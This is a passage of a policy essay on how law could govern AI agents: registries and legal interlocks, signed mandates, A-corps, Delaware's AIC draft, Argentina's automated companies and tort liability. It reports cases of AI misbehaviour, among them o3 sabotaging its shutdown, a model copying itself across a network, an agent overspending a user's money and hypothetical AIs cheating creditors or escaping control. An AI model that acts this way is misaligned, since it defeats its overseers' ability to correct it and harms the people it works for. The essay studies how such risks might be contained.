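2. The company signs one or more "smart legal instruments", which set the agent's authority in a form that software can evaluate. If it has a continuing relationship with the translation agency, both of them sign an instrument for that relationship.
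3. The agent prepares the $4,000 order. Before the order goes through, software on each side, called the "legal interlock", compares it with the signed instruments. An instrument can also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.
4. If the order fits, the interlock lets it through. If the agent tries to spend $6,000 on a $5,000 limit, the interlock blocks the order or passes it to a human.
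5. The company can revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a "legal kill switch".

In this design, the company provides the legally important signatures, not its software. The agent carries a credential and acts within an agreement that identified legal persons have already made. AP2's mandates do something similar for payments, but AULA is meant to cover any consequential act, including the use of data.

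Blycha and colleagues want governments to require AI agents to be registered before they can take part in the economy. They point out that companies must be registered before they can trade, as must cars before they can use public roads and ships before they can make international voyages. The requirement would cover every agent engaged in consequential activity and the data it acts on. A regulator could require each company's systems to refuse to deal with any agent without a valid registration.

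Proponents want agents registered early, because an agent registered late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions. They also worry about agents that copy themselves, citing a simplified Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four trials out of five. AULA would prevent such an agent from buying computing power from, or selling its work to, anyone who requires a registered credential, but it would not prevent the agent from breaking into a computer. AULA's value therefore depends heavily on how many businesses require the credential.

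The Anthropic figures measure the danger, not how well AULA would contain it. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation, a formal specification and a threat model (an account of the attacks the system has to withstand) as open questions. Businesses would need to know how often the interlock blocks lawful orders, how often it passes unlawful ones and how much delay it adds. Until someone measures these, AULA is better seen as a detailed design than a working safeguard.

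Governments would also have to decide whom to depend on. Blycha and colleagues would accept either a state registry or an accredited independent one, with or without a blockchain. But one company, Nooriam, developed and maintains the open protocols, so a country that adopted AULA would rely on Nooriam for specifications and certification unless a standards body took over, which Blycha and colleagues suggest.

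### What a signature by software shows

Critics of all these schemes can object that a signature is supposed to show that somebody understood a document and meant to be bound by it, but a valid signature from software shows only that the software had access to a key. Fisher and McCormack, who support signed agreements, warn that agents can accept terms without intending to honour them. On this view, a signed contract between two agents lacks the understanding and intent that make an agreement binding.

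Supporters reply that the signature records the principal's commitment, and the agent's state of mind is irrelevant. Scholz (2017) made a version of this argument in *Algorithmic Contracts*, before language models could make purchases. Scholz would treat an algorithm that does the work of a human negotiator as a "constructive agent", so that the company behind it has authorised or ratified the contract. In Scholz's view, this makes many contracts enforceable even when "black box" algorithms form them. Fisher and McCormack likewise think the useful question is whose authority an agent has and how far that authority extends.

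The reply seems right about whether a contract exists. Courts already hold people to terms they never read, so it would be odd to release a company because its software, rather than its purchasing manager, failed to consider a term.

But the reply works only for terms the principal has already committed to. If the marketing company signed a mandate for translation work up to $5,000 under New York law, the agent's signature on a $4,000 order adds little to what the company already promised. If the company only told the agent to "handle our international expansion", the signature is poor evidence that the company wanted any particular term, and the agency would have to rely on apparent authority instead.

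Signing also gives people a reason to stop and think. A manager who has to sign a contract may call a lawyer or at least sleep on it, but an agent that can sign thousands of contracts an hour provides no such pause. Businesses could restore some of that pause by having a human sign a framework agreement with each regular supplier and letting agents place orders under it. Companies already commonly use such agreements, and AULA's relationship contracts follow a similar pattern. This approach would help less with strangers, and agents are useful partly because they can deal with strangers quickly.

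### Putting "reasonable" into code

Even a principal who reads every word of an agreement may find that the program enforces something different. Contracts are full of standards such as "reasonable", "material" and "best efforts" because people cannot foresee every situation. Fisher and McCormack explain that blockchain programs handle these standards badly because every computer that maintains the blockchain must reach the same result from the same input, which leaves no room for interpretation. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, had planned for arbitrators to settle disputes over performance. The programs later called smart contracts could reliably carry out "if X then Y" but could not decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

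*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is one of the more careful attempts to handle terms that are hard to express in symbols. In its worked example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Some terms, such as a budget of €2,000, are easy to express in symbols, but whether a hotel suits the family is not. The parties therefore appoint an "expert", an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews, and agree not to book any hotel rated below 7 out of 10.

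The travel agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action, showing that the action keeps the contract, and a separate program checks the proof before the action is carried out. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It cannot prove that the hotel qualifies, because the expert has not rated it. The expert then gives the hotel a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating, so the agent has to book a hotel that scored 8 instead. The agency receives its €300 fee from escrow only when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted.

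Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold however badly the agent behaves, as long as the checking system is sound and the tools work as described. They acknowledge that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". The family wanted a suitable hotel, but the contract requires only a hotel that one model scored at 7 or more. If the hotel that scored 8 has a broken balcony rail that no photo showed, the agent has still kept the contract. A judge applying a standard of reasonable care could ask what the agency knew about the hotel and what the family had told it about the children.

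The law allows some substitution of this kind. Companies often agree to accept a surveyor's valuation as final, and the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in almost every American state, lets parties set their own measure of reasonableness unless it is "manifestly unreasonable". A rating by a model that both sides had tested might well meet that standard. A shop that chose the model that decides whether its televisions are defective would find the rating harder to defend, especially against a consumer.

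Users could avoid vague standards by naming exact features, but most people who ask an agent to find a good television for games do so because they don't know which features to ask for.

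## The view that an agent should act through a company with its own capital

Even a well-drafted agreement needs a party that can perform it or pay for failing to. Some lawyers and officials would meet this need by having the agent act through a company. The company would own the money, make the contracts and owe the debts, and the agent would run it. Other businesses could then deal with AI agents much as they already deal with companies whose managers they never meet.

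The arrangement also appeals to people who use agents, because limited liability protects them. Someone who puts $5,000 into a company for an agent to run would normally lose no more than that, whereas someone who gives the agent the login to a bank account could lose everything in it. This limit is also the main worry about the idea, since somebody else would bear any loss above $5,000.

Agents already run parts of businesses. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. The current proposals would go further and make an agent the legally recognised manager of a company.

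### Which human and which AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest theory behind this view. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

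An investigator would want to know which human was behind the act. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity. Thick identity concerns which AI actor did it. They define an actor as a set of models, copies and subagents that pursue the same goals, so the 17 copies might be one actor or 17.

Registers of agents mostly deal with thin identity, the link between an agent and a human. Arbel and colleagues think this is too little, because the human may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have been careful and still unable to predict what the agent would do. They compare an agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. They think the law should sometimes hold the employer liable, but that it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee, who could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

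A penalty also has to reach the right actor. Suppose courts always blame Anna for what her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. If each twin only cares that at least one of them prospers, punishing one achieves little, because she can give her money to the other beforehand. A court should treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI raise the same problem, because whether to treat them as one actor depends on their goals, and nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings.

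### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once the parties had recorded it publicly.

The order for the six-language manual might go like this:

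1. The head of the marketing company sets up an A-corp, puts $10,000 into it and gives a managing AI its master key, a secret code that can authorise anything the company may lawfully do.
2. The managing AI issues limited tokens to other AIs. One may compare translation agencies but spend nothing, and another may place orders of up to $5,000.
3. The second AI presents its token with the $4,000 order. The agency's software checks the signature against a public registry and confirms that the order falls within the token's limit.
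4. The agency now has a contract with the A-corp and can sue it if the balance doesn't arrive. A court that finds fraud or too little capital can also use the registry to identify the owner.

Any act that carried a valid credential would be the A-corp's act, and the company could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its job. This would remove most arguments about apparent authority. If a token had a $5,000 limit, a $6,000 order would fail the check. The agency would not need to know how many AIs took part, or whether any of them still existed.

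The rule also means that without a credential, the A-corp has legally done nothing. This works for contracts, where the other side can insist on a signature, but an agent that overwhelms a small retailer's website doesn't need to sign its requests, so the retailer might have no A-corp to sue. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public and penalise those who evade the requirement, but enforcing it would still depend on catching them.

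They favour limited liability as the default, partly to give people a reason to use A-corps. They also think existing exceptions, such as veil-piercing and liability for one's own negligence, would cover many cases in which a human could have prevented the harm. They would accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed it was needed.

### Would an AI protect the company's money?

Disclosed ownership gives A-corps their thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on an economic argument with six steps:

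- AI agents pursue goals and change course when the costs of an action change.
- Almost any goal requires resources, above all computing power, without which an AI cannot run.
- AIs will hold and spend those resources through A-corps.
- Courts can take an A-corp's assets when it breaks a contract or injures someone.
- The AI with the master key will therefore share real control only with AIs that have the same goals, and will monitor the others.
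- A-corps that share control badly will waste their money and close.

If all this holds, the surviving A-corps will behave like single actors with stable goals. They will usually avoid lawsuits, even if no AI inside them cares about the law, and nobody will have to work out how many AIs there are.

Arbel and colleagues assume only that AIs behave as if they were pursuing goals, not that they feel fear or desire. They have built a public simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. A model that responds to a penalty in a simulation might still ignore the chance of a lawsuit two years later.

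The claim about resources is true but may not support the conclusion drawn from it, because an agent needs money only until it has reached its goal. If the goal was to get a manual translated, the agent succeeds when the files arrive, and a judgment that takes all the A-corp's assets a year later does not change that. The argument works better for an agent that manages a warehouse for years, one of the paper's examples, than for one that completes a single short task.

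AIs also don't yet depend on A-corps for what they need. They run on computers that belong to providers and users, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no company of their own. Arbel and colleagues reply that in a world of A-corps, a runaway copy of an AI would be "effectively unbanked", because sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue. That would make it harder for the copy to buy computing power, but not to steal it.

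The main weakness of this arrangement is probably that the human owner can take the money out. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose AI has different goals might withdraw everything as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Few owners would agree to that today, and a prudent one might worry about what the AI would buy. If an AI has no use for the money beyond the owner's task, its reason to protect the money comes from its training and instructions, and the company adds little.

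The managing AI must also judge which other AIs share its goals. An AI told to book a flight to Istanbul may not know whether a copy told to book one to Copenhagen is a partner or a rival. It could test the copy with a small task, such as finding a taxi to the airport. But it is unclear how stable these loyalties are. In a 2025 experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down.

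Bankruptcy removes companies that run out of money, not necessarily those that do harm. An A-corp that overcharged thousands of customers by $90 each might outlast an honest competitor, because hardly any of them would sue over that amount. Human-run companies have the same problem, and governments regulate them partly for that reason.

These doubts do not undermine the case for A-corps as a source of thin identity. A company with disclosed owners, some money and verifiable credentials would be useful to the translation agency regardless of the goals of the AIs inside it. The prediction about thick identity is much more speculative and has not yet been tested in any market.

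### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies are registered, has drafted a law that would try part of this idea. Under the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the draft, and its spaces for a sponsor and a bill number are blank, although some coverage calls it a bill. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

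At first, AICs would exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state committee could exempt companies from particular rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each company's test would last at most 24. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that agents will trade regardless of what the law provides, and that a company gives injured parties a defined entity to claim against. They expect the business to move offshore, out of the courts' reach, if the United States offers agents no such legal form. Both have a stake in the plan, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would run the trial, and John Nay heads Norm Ai, a compliance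 software company helping to build the framework. The state also has an interest, because taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under section 81-702 only the owner can sue to enforce the company's rights.

### What the owner swears to

Under section 8005, an applicant must swear to several things before it can own an AIC:

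- It accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, with the Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes over the AIC's transactions.
- It will form the AIC and be its sole member.
- It will open its records to audit, report adverse events promptly and file regular reports.
- It will obey every law from which the committee has not exempted it.
- It has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent when the test ends or the state revokes permission.

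These acknowledgements show how a state can make binding terms a condition of trading without asking software to agree to anything. Instead, the promises come from somebody who can be punished for breaking them. The promise about termination is the most valuable and the easiest to get wrong, so the committee would benefit from asking for a demonstration.

Only organisations formed under Delaware law may apply, and individuals do not count as organisations, so the user who wanted a television could not use an AIC during the trial. The owner of every AIC would itself be a company or similar body, often with limited liability of its own. The public certificate would name that body but not necessarily any human behind it, and the application would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. This makes the draft weaker than the A-corp proposal on thin identity.

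### What the other side accepts

Section 8008 requires an AIC to disclose the owner's name, contact details and registration number before it interacts with a counterparty. It must also disclose that the owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. A counterparty that then transacts is deemed to have accepted Delaware's jurisdiction and the Court of Chancery as the exclusive forum, without having to sign anything or tick a box.

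The translation agency would know far more about its customer than before. But if the customer failed to pay, the agency would have to pursue $3,600 in a court best known for large corporate disputes, perhaps from another country. Legal fees could easily exceed the debt. The draft also doesn't require a human to see the disclosure. If the agency's own software received it and accepted the order, the agency could have given up the right to sue in its local court without any employee knowing.

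The definition of a counterparty also excludes individuals, and section 8007 allows an AIC to test its business only with counterparties. Read literally, these provisions would let an AIC sell to a company but not to a consumer. The drafters may not have meant this, since the disclosures must include instructions for counterparties on how to take consumer protection complaints to the Attorney General.

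If an AIC crashes a retailer's website, the retailer will have received no disclosure and accepted no forum. It could still sue, because participants remain liable for civil damages, but the liability shield might protect the owner even though the retailer was never warned about it. The retailer could reasonably reply that the disclosure describes the shield as applying "solely in connection with a transaction", and that it had no transaction with the AIC. The section that creates the shield has no such limit, so a court would have to reconcile the two.

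### An agent bound without signing

Section 81-206 binds the AIC, its owner and the AI agent to the operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules, "whether or not" any of them has signed it. Delaware already applies a similar rule to the human managers of limited liability companies. Section 81-206 is the most literal attempt so far to bind AI software itself to terms, and it does so without requiring the agent to accept them.

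The section seems to add little in practice. The AIC and its owner may enforce the agreement, but the agent has no money to pay damages. The owner could replace an agent that ignored a spending rule, but it could do that without the section. Section 81-301 imposes more useful duties. Under it, the manager must follow the agreement and document every action in a signed record, which would help the owner, and perhaps a creditor, show what went wrong. The draft also requires the owner to meet duties of loyalty and care to the AIC. That is more practical than the approach of the draft AI AGENT Act, which puts most such duties on the software.

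The rules on knowledge and intent could matter more. Section 81-103 presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A court would therefore not have to look for the programmer's state of mind, as the court did in *Quoine*. If a small office's agent ordered 101 two-packs of dog food from an AIC, the office could argue that the AIC is presumed to have known that the order was a mistake.

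The words "can derive" could be read broadly. Given enough time, a capable model might work out that a supplier had misread its own costs, or that a customer was close to bankruptcy. Courts would have to decide how much reasoning to presume the model had done. An AIC could probably rebut the presumption with evidence, though the draft doesn't explain how.

None of this applies to the owner, whose liability depends on their own conduct and knowledge. An AIC might be presumed to have intended a deception even if its owner is not.

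### When the owner has to pay

The owner's protection depends largely on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". An AIC qualifies only if it can stay in business, has enough capital for its type of business and can pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, and its cash and near-cash must at least equal that minimum. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, which the draft does not specify.

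Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the AIC has $60,000 in cash and no other assets. If it owes the translation agency $3,600, it needs assets of more than $53,600, so it passes. If another customer then brings a claim worth $20,000, the AIC needs more than $73,600 and fails, even though its cash still exceeds the minimum. The test counts contingent liabilities, but the draft has no method for valuing a lawsuit that the AIC might win.

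Under section 81-303, the AIC's debts are its own. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act, a creditor cannot hold the owner liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument or agent. The owner is still liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or willfully violate the law, or if it let the AIC do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

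Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield fails when the owner does not capitalise the company, but the text of section 81-303 is less helpful to creditors. Too little capital removes one of the owner's defences, and the agency would still have to prove that the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent.

Two other sections may help the agency much more. Under sections 81-402 and 81-403, the owner must add money as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. The owners of an ordinary company normally have no such duty. Read literally, the duty could cancel out the owner's limited liability. If a court ordered the AIC to pay $1 million, its liabilities would rise by $1 million, and the owner would have to put in about that much to restore the required margin. The owner would then be funding a debt that section 81-303 assigns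 to the AIC alone.

That was presumably not the intention. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to take part. An owner could also point to section 81-604, which limits its liability after dissolution to what it received in the winding-up, and so might dissolve the AIC quickly after a disaster. The legislature would need to decide whether the duty to add capital has a ceiling. How much capital would protect creditors is a separate, economic question. Even an unlimited duty would protect them only to the extent that the owner could pay, and the owner must prove its finances when it applies but faces no continuing test.

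Critics have focused on the shield, which the law professor Andrew Baker called excessively generous, with an underdeveloped justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His criticism seems fair if the duty to add capital is capped at a low amount, but much less fair if there is no cap. On October 26, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

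### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government went further than Delaware's on May 29, 2026, by sending its Congress a bill to overhaul the country's 1972 companies law. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could operate through algorithms or AI agents, with no employees, if its name included the word "Automated". The bill would also create a company type that runs on smart contracts and a blockchain.

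President Javier Milei has promoted these companies as ones that AI can run by itself, and the bill would make human shareholders optional. But it would still require humans in several roles, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The blockchain type of company would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Companies subject to money-laundering rules would need a human compliance officer, and directors would still be responsible for the actions of any AI system they set up or oversee.

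An unpaid supplier would gain little by pursuing most of these people. The legal representative signs documents and the compliance officer looks for money laundering, but neither guarantees the company's debts. If the promoter is liable only for obligations from the company's formation, a translation agency that took an order two years later could not rely on that liability. A supervising director, if the company had one, would be a better person to pursue.

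The bill is also looser than Delaware's draft. An AIC must keep to its stated purpose, whereas an Argentine company that stated no purpose could do anything lawful. Marval adds that registries and enforcement authorities could not issue resolutions that restrict the law's provisions. Marval's summary includes no equivalent of the continuing duty to fund an AIC. Without such a duty, an automated company could have a legal identity and hardly any capital. The bill was still before Congress in early July 2026.

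### The dispute over personhood

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that corporate law is meant to prevent. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), Milei answered that greater risks strengthen the case for legal personality, because people then have more need to identify the assets behind an activity. He would rather have a company's net worth to claim against than "no protection at all". This is a good argument if the company has some net worth, but legal personality only lets a company hold assets, and someone still has to provide them.

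They also disagree about punishment. Harari argued that an AI may be reckless because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei considered this inconsistent, since an AI with so much to lose ought to be more careful than a human executive. But both of Harari's claims could be true, because an AI desperate to avoid bankruptcy might obey the law while its company was doing well, then hide evidence or cheat creditors once the company was close to failing.

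Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the Dutch company an army, territory and the power to make treaties, while an automated company would be subject to a state that could dissolve it. The distinction is real, but it is less reassuring because the bill also limits what the regulators can do.

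Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This objection mostly doesn't apply to A-corps and AICs, in which the company has legal standing and the agent has none. Delaware's draft does count the agent as a "person" wherever it refers to the manager, but it gives the agent no property and no vote. The objection applies more to an Argentine company with no shareholders, because no human would own what the company earned.

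In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually be given legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Union never adopted the idea. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Under those laws an agent cannot be a party in its own right, but an AIC could probably still trade in those states because the legal person would be the company.

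In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued for banning companies that algorithms control, because they would be useful mostly for crime. Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents an AI from running a company with no human in charge, so a ban there would need new legislation. Arbel and colleagues take the opposite view from LoPucki. They think an AI with a lawful way to earn and keep money has less reason to seek it secretly, and that courts can confiscate money they can see. They concede that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop, but expect other A-corps that benefit from the legal order to help restrain it.

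LoPucki also feared that such companies would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can control access to their markets and to computing power. Still, Delaware depends on company fees, and The Next Web reports that Milei's government wants to attract AI ventures that would prefer not to be regulated. A competing jurisdiction could offer to drop Delaware's requirement that owners keep their AICs funded.

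## The view that people should be liable whatever the agent agreed to

Registers, signed agreements and special companies mostly depend on people choosing to use them. A small retailer whose website is knocked offline by an agent has signed nothing, and the agent's operator may not have joined any scheme. Some lawyers therefore think the people who control an agent and profit from it should be liable for the damage it does, whatever the agent agreed to, much as employers are liable for their staff and manufacturers for their products.

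In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat an AI agent as a technology that some people use and that affects other people. Their basic rule is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. If a company would be liable when its purchasing manager lied to a supplier, it should also be liable when its software makes the same false statement.

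Lies are a difficult case because fraud depends on what the liar knew and intended, and Ayres and Balkin think that current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense. A company could then escape liability for fraud by letting software negotiate. They suggest two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin think that courts consider people's actual state of mind largely to protect human freedom, and that software has no such freedom to protect. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation suits so that fear of a lawsuit does not silence their critics.

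Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law can attribute an agent's conduct to people without making the agent a legal person. They would use a set of factors to decide when to treat that conduct as intentional. They think this approach would achieve the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood.

### Who should answer

Up to four parties may have some control over what an agent does. Besides the user and the provider, there may be a deploying business, which offers the agent to customers or uses it in its own work, and a model developer, which trained the agent's AI model. One company can have several of these roles.

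Ayres and Balkin would hold people liable as principals for what agents do on their behalf, as designers or supervisors who took too little care, and as hosts who offered others a program they should have known was dangerous. These grounds can overlap, so an injured person might have claims against several companies.

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, divides responsibility according to who chose to rely on the agent. Herbosch uses the economics of accident law, in which a good rule gives each party a reason to take the right amount of care. Someone who knowingly chooses an unreliable agent can check its work or do without it, and would have less reason to do either if the developer covered every loss. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car did not choose to rely on it, and Herbosch thinks such involuntary victims should have a claim against both the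 developer and the deployer.

Herbosch would hold deployers to a duty of care that rises with what they know about the agent, rather than making them strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. This would give developers a reason to inform deployers. Developers would face stricter rules, especially for complex systems whose risks they cannot fully explain to customers. In American product liability law, manufacturers are already strictly liable for manufacturing defects, while liability for a defective design usually depends on whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect.

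This approach would often leave users with part of their own losses. OpenAI's Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation, according to ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). A user who was clearly warned of that risk and given an easy way to require confirmation would have a weaker claim than one who had neither. The same reasoning could decide who pays the $90 for returning the television.

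### One outage under four rules

Suppose the user found the shopping agent on a price-comparison website. The website is the deploying business, a provider runs the agent for it, and another company developed the model. While looking for a television, the agent sends 200,000 requests in an hour to a small retailer, whose site goes down for the afternoon. The retailer loses $5,000 in sales, but nothing is physically damaged.

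Under negligence, the retailer has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The user only asked for a television, and the developer may have trained the model carefully, so the provider is the most likely defendant. American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If a cap on requests would cost $2,000 and prevent ten such outages a year, the provider should have added one. The comparison website might share the blame if it had switched off an existing cap. The provider could not excuse itself by calling the agent unpredictable. Herbosch explains that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

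Even if the retailer proved all this, it could still lose, because American negligence law generally doesn't compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage, unless the parties had a special relationship. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the rule with an escaped parrot that appears to give stock tips. Anyone who followed the tips and lost money would have no claim against the parrot's owner. Under current doctrine, people defrauded by an AI model would likewise have no claim against its developer, even if the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cases in which a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

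Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Comparing prices was the agent's job, so the comparison website might have to pay. But a court might decide that the agent was working for the user, who would then owe $5,000 because of a search for a $600 television. The retailer would also have to show that the agent's conduct would have been a legal wrong if a human had done it. Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's belongings) might fit, because American courts have applied it to automated traffic that impaired a company's servers. This claim requires an intentional act, so Ayres and Balkin's presumption about intention could help the retailer.

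This rule works less well when an agent strays from its task. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. If a human employee did this, the employer would not normally be liable, but the stranger could sue the employee, whereas someone defrauded by an AI agent may have nobody to sue.

Product liability covers companies that make or sell defective products. An agent with no cap on its requests may well have a defective design, but the retailer would probably recover nothing, because American product liability excludes pure economic loss. A court might also decide that an agent running on the provider's servers is a service and not a product.

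Strict liability could produce the most certain result if a legislature wrote the rule for this kind of loss. A statute could make providers pay for the losses from every outage their agents cause, including lost sales. The retailer would then have to prove only whose agent caused the outage and how much the outage cost.

The example is a problem for the view that existing tort law needs only small changes. Accident law developed mostly around injured people and damaged property, but agents that shop, book and pay will mostly cause financial losses. Existing law probably deals better with a delivery robot that breaks someone's leg than with an agent that costs a retailer an afternoon's sales.

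### Treating AI development like blasting

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts could impose strict liability on the developers of the most advanced AI systems without new legislation. Courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which can cause serious harm even when people are careful. Weil would treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as another such activity.

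Weil objects to negligence liability because courts ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip justified the danger of driving such a large car. If someone bypassed a model's safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam, a developer that had completed the usual safety tests would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards might fail. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider that risk when deciding whether to release the model at all.

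Some disasters would bankrupt any developer, so the threat of paying for them does little to deter it. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that a developer risked such a disaster. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The damages would reflect both their injuries and the larger danger that the system's behaviour revealed. This works only if such near misses are common. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten, only up to ten times that loss.

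Weil's argument is much stronger for frontier AI development than for everyday purchases. Strict liability for a dangerous activity covers only the harms that make the activity dangerous, and ending up with an unsuitable television is not one of them. Even a court that accepted the argument would have little reason to apply the same liability rule to a florist who orders vases through an agent as to someone who uses dynamite.

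### Terms for users and strict liability for third parties

The law professor Nancy Kim, in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* (2026), would give terms of service a limited role. She expects them to be the most common way of regulating AI in the near future, because companies can write them faster than courts and legislatures can act. But companies also use them to shift legal responsibility to their customers.

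Under Kim's framework, a court would first ask whether a term asserts the company's property rights or reduces rights the other party already has. It would then identify the harm and its cause. If a user suffered the harm, the court could apply terms that assert the company's property rights, including a code of conduct for using the service. If a third party suffered it, strict liability would apply.

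A provider could therefore forbid customers from using its agent to overload websites, and could probably close the account of anyone who did. But it could not use those terms to avoid paying the retailer. This seems sensible, because the user at least had a chance to reject the terms, while the retailer never saw them.

Indemnity clauses could undermine the arrangement. The provider might pay the retailer $5,000 and then demand the same sum from the user, who had agreed to cover the provider's losses. The provider would then have less reason to cap requests. Such a clause reduces the user's existing rights, so a court that followed Kim would have good grounds not to enforce it.

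### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved that October, is already in force. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the resulting section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would rule out an argument like Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

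But the law rules out only that defence. A provider could still argue that its agent did not cause the outage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the comparison website was more at fault. The law also creates no new right to compensation, so a retailer with no claim for pure economic loss still has none.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts assessing a product must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person, whatever terms the user or the agent accepted.

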